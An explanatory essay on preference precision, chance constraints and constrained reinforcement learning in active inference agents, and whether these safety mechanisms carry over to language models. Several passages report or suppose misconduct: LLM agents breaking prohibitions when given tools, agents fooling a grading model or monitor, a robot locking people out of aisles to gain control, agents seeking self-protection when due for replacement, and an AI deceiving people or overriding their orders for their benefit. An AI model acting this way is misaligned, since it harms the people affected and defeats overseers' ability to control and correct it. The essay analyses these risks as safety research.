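Van de Laar and colleagues built a second drone with a Gaussian preference instead of the constraint. The preference peaks at a height of 2 and puts 1% of its probability below 1, to match the constraint. They ran each drone 10,000 times, with a downdraft partway through. The share of runs in which the drone was below 1 mostly stayed under the 1% target for the chance-constrained drone, but systematically exceeded it for the second drone. The second drone also flew downwards whenever it was above 2, although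 it was already safe.

Van de Laar and colleagues explain the difference by where each rule applies. The chance constraint limits the posterior, which is what the agent predicts after taking everything into account. The Gaussian is a prior, which is only one input to that prediction, so the posterior can still break a limit that the prior meets. A drone that aims for 2 in this wind ends up below 1 about 1.3% of the time. Sharpening the preference wouldn't help, because large movements carry almost no penalty in these runs and the drone already aims exactly at the peak.

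A designer could close this gap by moving the peak from 2 to 2.04. The downward corrections occur because the Gaussian penalises caution, and a one-sided preference would avoid them. The constraint's advantage is that it adjusts to the agent's uncertainty. If the variance of the wind doubled and both drones knew it, the constrained drone would aim for 2.47 and keep its risk at 1%. The drone with the preference would still aim for 2, and its risk would rise to 5.7%.

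The limit is not absolute. When van de Laar and colleagues gave the constrained drone a precise preference for gentle movements, it climbed more slowly and stayed in violation for longer. This can happen because the correction applies to the prediction, which meets the 1% limit even if the drone chooses too small a climb. The limit also applies to each step separately, so a drone that ran exactly at its limit for ten steps would have an almost 10% chance of at least one violation. The drone's free energy leaves out information gain, so the simulation can't show whether curiosity would interfere with the limit.

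This 2021 result comes from one simple simulation and seems to have had no direct successor. *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference* (2025) also brings constraints into control by inference, but it penalizes violations and treats a lower penalty as a higher likelihood. That is closer to a preference than to a stated limit. *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025) uses similar computations to steer a robot whose dynamics are unknown at first, and it relies on goal priors.

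### A price that the agent computes

The multiplier and the log-preference gap are both prices in nats. A designer sets the gap by hand, through the preference precision, and it stays the same whatever the agent predicts. The agent computes the multiplier from the stated risk level, and it changes with the prediction:

| Predicted chance of a violation before correction | Price at a limit of 1% (nats) |
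|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 3% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 7.5 |

Setting the weight on safety by hand can be difficult because a small change may change the risk a lot. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a robot that could reach its target through a narrow slit in an obstacle or by a longer route around it. With a weight of 16 on arriving safely, the robot succeeded in 47% of runs. A weight of 18 raised this to 64%, and 20 raised it to 96%.

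Computing the multiplier from the limit saves the designer from having to work out the right gap, but when the limit applies to the average over many trips, the robot uses up its whole allowance of risk. Suppose the warehouse robot may choose its route at random, as long as its average risk of contact is at most 1%. Its best strategy is to take the fast route on 18% of trips and the slow route on the rest, which brings the average to exactly 1%. The multiplier is then 20.4 nats, the gap at which the two routes tie. If an urgent parcel makes punctuality worth ten nats, the multiplier rises to 204 nats and the robot still takes the fast route on 18% of trips.

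Random mixing of plans can produce perverse behaviour, as Schmid and colleagues show with a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60%, using as little movement as possible. The standard method met the limit by often giving up near the start, which took almost no movement, and otherwise taking long, cautious routes. In four environments, its failed trips used between 0.7 and 1.0 units of movement, and its successful ones between 9 and 16. Schmid and colleagues then changed the objective to count only the movement used in successful trips. With this change, the robot failed only as a by-product of risky manoeuvres, and its successful trips used less movement in all four environments. A designer can also prevent random mixing by requiring each plan to meet the limit on its own, which keeps the warehouse robot off the fast route altogether.

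### Limits in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same kind of price. The agent maximises reward while keeping its average safety cost below a limit, and a common rule adjusts the multiplier during training:

new λ = max( 0, λ + step size × (cost − limit) )

The penalty multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this rule in 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks, such as reaching a goal without touching hazards. They compared it with a more elaborate controller and with the best fixed multiplier from a sweep of 25 values. They tested each method with two limits per task, making 16 cases. The average safety cost exceeded the limit in 4 cases with the simple rule and in 7 with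 each of the other two methods. Many of these excesses were small, but the controller once produced a cost of 27 against a limit of 10. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that such methods don't strictly enforce constraints, and they ask whether designers should train with a tighter limit than they need.

One problem is that the penalty weight tends to overshoot and oscillate, which *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce with a better controller. A limit on average cost also gives little information about how often violations occur, since a few severe violations and many minor ones can have the same average. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget, which is closer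 to what van de Laar and colleagues did.

Safe RLHF applies the method to language models, with one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a statistical guarantee.

### A minimum weight for safety

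In theory, the multiplier can rise as far as necessary. In practice, researchers often cap it, which makes the penalty for a violation finite again. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts it to a fixed range when training a small language model. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap at the largest tested value at which the agent keeps more than 75% of the reward it would earn without the constraint, which gives caps from 1 to 30 in five environments. This method protects task performance from the safety constraint. A designer who cares more about safety would instead want a minimum value for the multiplier.

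A minimum log-preference gap is useful because the multiplier is zero whenever the agent is within its limit, so the limit alone gives the agent no reason to choose the safer of two permitted plans. Suppose the robot has a 1% limit and two permitted routes, with risks of 0.1% and 0.9%. If the riskier route is better for the task by even 0.01 nats, the robot takes it. Adding a permanent gap of 20 nats lowers the riskier route's score by 0.16 nats relative to the safer one, which outweighs the 0.01-nat advantage, so the robot takes the safer route.

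A minimum weight on safety is most needed when an agent sets its own priorities. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to weight achievement, energy and safety according to the situation, with survival as its only reward. The weights must add up to one, but this alone doesn't stop the safety weight from shrinking to almost nothing when that helps the agent survive. *MATO* (2026), a method that reweights a language model's objectives as it generates text, keeps the weights near the ones the user chose, which a designer could use as a soft minimum. The weights can matter a great deal. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused a request for explicit content, while one with a weight of 0.5 offered a milder version.

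Raising the minimum without limit leads to a lexicographic order, which puts safety strictly before the task. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains agents in this order, first on avoiding crashes, then on speed limits and finally on reward, so it doesn't have to search for the right weights in every task. Such an order would leave the warehouse robot waiting, whereas a stated limit on the probability of violation lets it stop improving safety once it meets the limit and deliver the parcel.

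### A gatekeeper with a hidden preference

So far, the agent has checked its own plans. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, by Walters and colleagues, instead uses a separate program, a gatekeeper, to score the plans against a preference prior that the agent can't see. The gatekeeper intervenes if the score crosses a threshold. Hiding the prior is meant to make it harder for the agent to find plans that score well without being safe.

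The researchers tested the idea on a simulated highway with 24 vehicles. Half were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively. The other 12 could drive in a "Hotshot" style, with tailgating and risky lane changes, or in a "Defensive" one. Gatekeepers controlled either 4 or all 12 of these and switched them between the two styles. The hidden preference was for a low loss. The loss combined departures from a target speed, collisions, and driving close to other vehicles or at very different speeds from them.

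Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible ten-step futures and used the average loss as its score. It then replaced that score with the average for the vehicles around it. The vehicle changed gradually to defensive driving when the new score rose above 2.2, and changed back when it fell below 1.8. These limits are 10% above and below a threshold of 2, which the researchers chose by rule of thumb, and the gap between them prevents constant switching.

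Walters and colleagues ran each arrangement 1,200 times for 80 steps. With 4 gatekeepers, the vehicles crashed slightly but measurably less than when all 12 drove as Hotshots. With 12 gatekeepers, they crashed about as rarely as all-defensive traffic for the first half of the run, and more often after that. In the first half, they drove nearly as close to their target speed as the Hotshots, although usually 10% to 40% of them were in defensive mode. Around step 25, their loss was well below that of either style alone. Some vehicles still crashed, as some did when all drove defensively.

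Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms because the highway was fully observable, so preference precision matters here only relative to the threshold. Multiplying all the log-preferences by ten would multiply the score by ten, and the threshold would have to be ten times higher to have the same effect. If the hidden preference covered only contact, the threshold would set a limit on the probability of contact. With a gap of 36.8 nats and a threshold of 0.368, for example, the gatekeeper would intervene whenever the predicted chance of contact exceeded 1%.

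The highway gatekeepers had no such limit, because their loss also rewarded speed, which could offset some danger. Averaging over neighbours can also hide danger. If one vehicle scores 5 and its four neighbours score 1 each, the average is 1.8, and a gatekeeper would not intervene. The experiment also didn't test whether hiding the preferences helps, since the vehicles followed fixed driving rules and couldn't have learned to exploit the preferences.

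### What still depends on the model

A limit on probability applies to the agent's prediction, so it fails when the prediction is too optimistic. If the robot believes that the fast route has a 0.5% risk, a limit of 1% permits that route and adds no penalty. A log-preference gap would still add a penalty, and a gap above 250 nats would keep the robot on the slow route. This is another reason to combine a limit with a minimum gap. Likewise, if the drone believes that the wind's variance is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, it aims too low, and its chance of ending up below 1 is 5% instead of 1%.

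A designer who knows how wrong the model could be can tighten the limit to compensate. Schmid and colleagues divided a continuous space into small cells for planning, and proved a bound on how much this approximation can reduce the probability of staying safe. The bound grows with the length of the run and the size of the cells. If the bound is 0.5 percentage points, a designer who wants to guarantee 99% safety must require 99.5% in the approximate model. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for learned models. A safety condition checked on the model carries over to the real system only if it includes an allowance for the model's error.

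The agent may also be wrong about what counts as a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) studied agents that learn a safety cost from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs. The usual method learns which run is worse but not by how much, and tends to underestimate the average cost, so the agent can conclude that it is within the limit when it isn't. Li and colleagues correct for this by training the model to put the cost of every unsafe run a clear margin above the limit.

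Keeping the gatekeeper separate from the agent allows it to have a better model than the agent does. On the highway, the gatekeepers could simulate traffic with full knowledge of its state, which a real car wouldn't have. Even with a perfect simulator, 128 futures are too few to reveal rare dangers reliably. They would miss an accident with a 1% chance 28% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance, like contact on the slow route, 88% of the time.

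### When no plan meets the limit

When a tour group fills the warehouse and every option has a 5% risk of contact, a 1% limit rules them all out. The robot's behavior then depends on how its program handles that case.

The method of van de Laar and colleagues would hide the problem. If the drone is too weak to climb against a downdraft and has a 50% chance of falling below 1, the correction rescales its prediction until the predicted chance is 1%. The drone would appear to meet its limit even though half of its flights would fail. A designer therefore has to monitor either the uncorrected prediction or the size of the multiplier, which in this case stays at 4.6 nats.

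With the update rule from reinforcement learning, the multiplier on the safety constraint keeps rising for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for self-driving cars, uses the multiplier to diagnose the car's situation. Zero means that the situation is safe, a finite value that the car is on the boundary, and an infinite value that no action can satisfy the constraint. In practice, the program treats any value above a set threshold as infinite. A rising multiplier also pushes the agent towards its least dangerous option, but in the crowded warehouse it cancels out, as a fixed gap does.

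Schmid and colleagues assume that at least one plan meets the limit, and note that a designer can check this beforehand by computing the safest possible plan. The highway gatekeeper switches to defensive driving when the score is too high, whether or not that would lower the score.

None of these methods removes the need for a fallback. The robot could take the plan with the lowest predicted risk and, if several tie, stop and call for help. Stopping works in a warehouse, where a stationary robot does little harm. A drone would fall if it stopped its motors, so its designer would need to prepare a safe landing in advance and add a second limit that keeps the drone within reach of a place to land.

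## Does the mechanism carry over to large AI systems?

The warehouse robot has a short list of possible outcomes, and its designer can look up the log-preference gap between any two of them. A large language model has no such list. It produces text piece by piece, and any preferences it has are somewhere in its billions of weights. A designer can try to give it a sharp safety preference by writing the preference as an instruction, building an active inference program around the model, or training the preference into the weights.

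Kulveit considers language models closely related to active inference agents, because both work by predicting what comes next. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit says the main difference is that a language model lacks a fast feedback loop between acting and perceiving. Its answers change the world, but the changes reach it slowly, if at all, through later training. Kulveit's paper *Predictive Minds* lists reasons why this loop may soon close, and warns that a model might then try to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world. Agents that call software tools and read the results have since partly closed the loop within a single task.

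### Safety rules written as sentences

Wen proposes to write the whole generative model in plain language. A becomes hypotheses about what the agent should observe, B short causal stories about what actions do, C value statements, and D initial assumptions. The agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Each agent passes preferences down to the agents below it, which report their prediction errors back up. Each preference has a precision, which represents the upper agent's confidence in it. The higher the precision, the more the preference acts as a command and the less free the lower agent is to respond to new evidence. The designer starts the system with "immutable safety constraints" in its prompts.

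The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Wen proposes tests on a set of abstract puzzles, which would measure how well the agents respond to human correction and how far they drift from their original constraints. The paper also names four areas where the design could fail:

- Reasoning in natural language creates so many combinations that the cost may cancel out the safety benefits, and it makes faults hard to trace.
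- Natural language may not make a system as transparent as it seems.
- Competition and selection among agents in real use could lead to dangerous strategies.
- Coordination could break down as the number of specialised agents grows.

It is also unclear whether the safety constraints would stay "immutable". When the system's prediction errors stop falling, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. Wen says that preferences stay consistent with human values as they pass down the hierarchy, but describes no mechanism that would stop the high-level agent from omitting or rewording a safety constraint.

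A companion paper, *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025), gives the example of a laboratory assistant that notices its sample turning acidic. Its preferences include avoiding spills. It can add a concentrated base at once and risk a dangerous splash (expected free energy 0.6), ask a human (0.4), or measure the acidity and then add the base carefully (0.2). It measures first because that option has the lowest expected free energy. The scores are only illustrative, and the constraint they imply is weak. If they are in nats, a deadline that made speed worth an extra half a nat would lead the assistant to add the base at once. Even without a deadline, an assistant that chose by softmax with a policy precision of 1 would do so 27% of the time.

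### What a precision means when the preference is a sentence

One of Wen's sample preferences asks an agent to keep its solutions simple "with 95% confidence". A similar sentence for the warehouse robot might be "avoid touching people with 99% confidence". A language model could interpret it in at least three ways:

- If 99% is the preferred probability of no contact, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 nats. That is far below the 20.4 nats needed, so the robot takes the fast route.
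- If the sentence sets a limit of 1% on the chance of contact, the robot takes the slow route.
- If the robot must be 99% sure of its estimates before it moves, it may stay where it is and gather more information.

A numerical agent's program fixes which of these the number means, but a language model interprets the sentence each time it reads it, and its interpretation may change with the surrounding text. Words such as "never" or "under no circumstances" have the same problem. They probably make a rule firmer, but nobody can say by how many nats without testing, and an equally forceful sentence about the deadline may cancel the effect.

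Wen's agents also compare and rank plans in words, whereas a numerical agent multiplies the probability of a violation by its penalty. A ranking can be correct without that calculation, but it gives a designer no threshold to check. As a safeguard, the agents interpret two equivalent formulas for expected free energy and repeat the analysis until the interpretations agree. This would catch some errors, but not one that the language model makes under both formulas, such as overlooking a hazard.

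Experiments show that a language model can follow a rule when it writes text but break it when it acts through tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, under a policy that prohibited certain transfers. When the model could only write text, it never gave advice that broke the policy. When it also had a tool for making transfers, with the same prompts and policy, it attempted or completed prohibited ones in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so low policy precision can't explain these violations.

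Newer models may do better, but the gap between judgement and action has not closed. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that, in three model architectures, the internal variables that strongly control a model's verdict on whether an action is safe only weakly control whether it prefers to take the action. A model can therefore contain the information that a plan is forbidden without this having much effect on its choice. In an active inference agent, by contrast, the preference is built into the score.

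Context can weaken a restriction too. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small open models on queues of ten items, such as files to clean up or refunds to approve. The seventh item was restricted, for example because the file was under a legal hold, though the instructions did not state the rule explicitly. The third item was either ordinary or a permitted item that resembled the restricted one. Handling the look-alike correctly led models to break the restriction later, and recent models were susceptible as well. The precedent didn't change which action was right, and two larger models serving as reviewers judged releasing the restricted item to be a violation in every case.

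A designer can still estimate the strength of a written rule by experiment, just as they can estimate the effective penalty in a numerical program. For a language model, the result would hold only for the wording and context tested, so the designer would have to repeat the test in many contexts and look at the weakest result.

### Working systems

The number can keep its exact meaning if an ordinary program does the arithmetic and the language model only supplies observations. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) describes a research assistant built this way. The active inference program chooses among 33 combinations of prompts and 11 web searches, and a small language model grades the results for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. The program assigns a preference of −32 to having no information, 8 to basic information and 64 to detailed information.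 The agent mostly searched in its first 40 or so steps and mostly tested prompts after that.

The preference gap between detailed information and none is 96 nats. An equally wide gap against contact would keep the warehouse robot off the fast route for any task gain below 4.7 nats, so very sharp preferences are practical in such a program. But Prakki included no safety rule. If a designer added one, the grading model would have to detect violations, as the bumper does for the robot. If the grading model recognised 90% of violations and raised a false alarm on 10% of harmless results, the gap needed to keep the robot off the fast route would rise from 20.4 to 25.5 nats. An agent that chooses its own prompts might also find ones whose violations the grading model misses, which would be like covering the bumper.

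Other designs do not use the exact quantities. In *Orchestrator*, Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025) had groups of small language models solve mazes. They could not get the probabilities needed to calculate free energy from the models, so they replaced part of the calculation with a penalty for inefficient behaviour, such as backtracking and revisiting dead ends. The resulting score determines what advice the program inserts into each agent's prompt. On medium mazes, the success rate rose from 11% to as much as 100% over 25 runs. However, the program caps the penalty at 2, so a safety rule added to it could never contribute more than 2 to the score.

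In some systems, changing the precision of preferences has no effect. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) uses expected free energy to decide when an AI agent should ask a question before it acts. It tests seven commercial language models on Twenty Questions with 25 to 300 candidates. The preferences over answers are flat, so the best question is the most informative one, and raising a flat distribution to any power leaves it flat. A rule against some questions, such as asking for a password, would need a preference that isn't flat. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) does include preferred outcomes when it chooses a chatbot's next conversational move, but it uses them to steer the conversation towards a desired response.

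Work on robots has come closer to the original mechanism. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) controlled a simulated household robot with a hierarchy in which the actions chosen at one level become the preferences of the level below. Wen's hierarchy has the same structure, but the robot's levels exchange states and positions instead of sentences. The robot outperformed the best previous methods on three long tasks, such as tidying five objects. It avoids obstacles at the lowest level, in the controller that moves the joints, rather than at the level that plans the task.

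Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, used an explicit preference precision on a real robot arm that moved coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan. The goal is a Gaussian around a target observation, and its precision sets the weight on reaching the goal relative to exploring, for example by lifting the pot's lid to see inside. One precision covers the entire goal, so raising it would put more weight on reaching the target but would not make the arm any more likely to avoid a hand in the way.

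No one appears to have measured, in any of these systems, how often an agent breaks a safety rule as the rule's precision rises. The self-driving car of Constant and colleagues faced a rule, but in a small hand-built model. Researchers have run a similar experiment with a related method. In *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference*, a simulated wheeled robot had to pass an obstacle, and one parameter set how steeply its controller penalised getting close. Over 50 simulations, the number of violations fell from 56 at a setting of 2 to 11 at a setting of 5, and to none at 10 or above. A comparable curve for a language-model agent would show whether precision still controls violations at that scale.

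### The nearest counterpart in current training

Developers usually adjust a language model after its initial training by rewarding responses that people, or another model, prefer. As *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes, practical methods usually keep the outputs close to those of a reference model. A common way to do this in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Training then maximises

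E( r(y) ) − β KL( P(y) ‖ P₀(y) )

where y is an output, r its reward, P the model in training and P₀ the starting model. (This β is the weight of the penalty, so it works in the opposite direction to preference precision.) Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

− β KL( P(y) ‖ P\*(y) ) + constant

with

P\*(y) = P₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible P is P\*. The expression has the form of the risk term, with P\* in the place of the preference prior. The gap between a permitted and a forbidden output is

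L = ln( P₀(permitted)/P₀(forbidden) ) + ( r(permitted) − r(forbidden) )/β

The first part comes from the starting model and the second from the reward, with 1/β as its precision.

Suppose the starting model gives a forbidden answer to some question 1% of the time, and the designer sets the reward at −10 for that answer and 0 for all others.

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Gap (nats) | Probability of the forbidden answer at the optimum |
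|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.37% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 14.6 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 104.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

A very negative reward therefore acts like a very low preferred probability. Only a reward of minus infinity removes the answer completely, unless the starting model already gives it zero probability, and then no reward can bring it back. Helpfulness and harm also add up as they do in C. If the forbidden answer received a reward of 8 for helpfulness, its total would be −2, and with β at 1 its probability would rise to 0.14%. Lowering β would strengthen the effect of both rewards without changing their ratio.

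The starting model's part of the gap depends on the prompt. Suppose someone words the question so that the starting model gives the forbidden answer 99% of the time. With β at 1 and the reward unchanged, the gap shrinks from 14.6 to 5.4 nats, and the trained model gives the answer about once in 220 attempts instead of once in 2.2 million.

The formula describes an ideal result that training only approaches. Most reinforcement learning improves a model by sampling its answers and scoring them. Once the forbidden answer has a probability of 1 in 2.2 million, a million samples have a 63% chance of not including it, so training can hardly lower that probability further. The optimum for the training prompts is also weak evidence of how the model behaves on prompts unlike them.

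The analogy doesn't extend to how the agent uses its preferences. An active inference agent forecasts the consequences of each plan and scores them when it has to choose. A trained model doesn't need to make such a forecast, because training has already adjusted its weights towards outputs that scored well. The KL objective also has no term for information gain. A designer can change an entry in C and see the effect at the agent's next decision, but a new reward has no effect on a model without more training. Nobody can tell from the weights how far the model's behaviour is from what the new reward favours.

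Developers can also keep safety separate from the reward, as in Safe RLHF. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise applies constrained reinforcement learning to a model's choice of words, but learns the constraints from data. This approach resembles a chance constraint more than a sharp preference.

### A precise rule can still be the wrong rule

Precision determines how a constraint ranks against the agent's other preferences, but it doesn't make the content of the constraint right. Suppose the designer forbids the state "the robot is touching a person", and the robot finds that it can push a trolley down the fast route. The trolley hits someone on 5% of trips, but the robot never touches anyone, so the penalty for this plan is zero at any gap. Sharpening the preference makes the trolley plan more attractive compared with the slow route, where the robot still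 has a 0.1% chance of contact.

Wen similarly objects that rewards would require engineers to foresee every hazard and write a penalty for it. Putting "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" into C doesn't solve this problem, because the rule doesn't cover toxic fumes. A language model may well infer a wider concern for safety from a rule about spills, which is an advantage over a table of numbers. But that advantage comes from what the model has learned about what people mean, and precision adds nothing to it.

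### Gaining control in order to be safe

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Resources, accurate information and continued operation are the usual examples, and all tend to lower expected free energy. An agent that plans far ahead can bring about its preferred outcomes more reliably if it has more power over its surroundings, and the information term in expected free energy gives it a separate reason to seek more sensors and data. The pursuit of instrumental goals is also a worry with agents that maximise reward. Soft preferences may reduce this worry, but sharp ones make an active inference agent closely resemble a reward maximiser.

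A sharp safety preference can even strengthen the incentive. Suppose the warehouse robot can lock people out of all the aisles and then take the fast route without risk. With a gap of 36.8 nats, its best alternative is the slow route, which scores 1.04 nats worse per trip, so locking the doors gains 104 nats over 100 trips. With a gap of 1,000 nats, the gain is 200 nats. Increasing the gap to make the robot more careful therefore nearly doubles the value it places on controlling where people go. Adding a preference against locking doors would deal with this case, but only if the designer had thought of it.

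Wen expects instrumental goals to emerge in the proposed system. The agents may hoard useful observations, form coalitions, protect themselves and build reputations that help them bargain for resources. Wen recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents due for replacement. As safeguards, Wen proposes requiring agents to state every instrumental goal in natural language, as an extension of their core preferences, and letting people audit the agents' record of prediction errors. The robot could meet the first requirement honestly by writing "lock the doors to protect people". A person who read that could object, so the safeguard depends on someone reading it in time and having the authority to refuse.

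### Learning what people prefer

Supporters of active inference propose to solve the problem of content by letting the agent learn what people want. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, start from the idea that an agent's model of the world contains its preferences. An AI system that inferred a person's model would therefore learn what that person prefers, and could ask questions where it was unsure. They define a person's well-being as the log-probability of that person's experiences under the person's own model, and harm as its negative.

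They use the definition to sketch Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The robot gets a preference prior over harm, for example one that falls exponentially as harm increases. The log-preference is then −κh for an amount of harm h, so κ is a preference precision. The robot starts with flat preferences about everything else and learns others only as they help it prevent harm. It might learn to obey orders and protect itself in this way.

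The penalty for harm in this design is finite, and safety comes first because nothing competes with it. For several people, Da Costa and colleagues suggest multiplying identical preferences, so the penalties add up. The robot would then inflict 3 nats of harm on one person to spare four others 1 nat each, since 3κ is less than 4κ. Raising κ would not change that choice. The First Law as Asimov wrote it would forbid the act. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of joint preference a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

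The definition of harm has its own weakness, because people expect many things they don't want. Someone with a chronic illness may confidently predict another day of pain. If the robot learned that prediction as part of its model of the person, a day without pain would count as a surprise and therefore as harm. In the theory, a person's deepest expectations are of things they need, such as health. But the robot would still have to separate those expectations from ordinary forecasts using only what the person says and does, and for that it would need the distinction Champion and colleagues draw between a forecast and a target.

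Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Understanding people doesn't make an agent benevolent, since it could use the same knowledge to manipulate them, and even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. Their robot would do what it thought best for someone even against that person's explicit orders. They conclude that such agents should have limited power to intervene until they understand better than any human what benefits people. No one has yet built an agent that can learn the structure of other agents' models in this way. They cite AXIOM, a system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that parts of the programme work.

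### Can people inspect the preferences?

Supporters also reply that explicit preferences can be inspected. This is true of the warehouse robot, whose designer can read the gap, calculate the risk it permits and correct it. But Wen argues that in complex environments, preference matrices become as hard to interpret as a neural network's weights. That is the reason for moving to natural language. Anyone can read a rule written that way, but the experiments with tools showed that the rule may not control the action.

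Prakki's arrangement avoids part of this dilemma because a person can check the same numerical preferences that the program uses to choose. A designer could build a safety rule into such a program, or into a separate gatekeeper, without trusting a language model to obey a written instruction. But the language model would still estimate what each plan might lead to, and inspecting the preferences would not reveal a risk it had underestimated.
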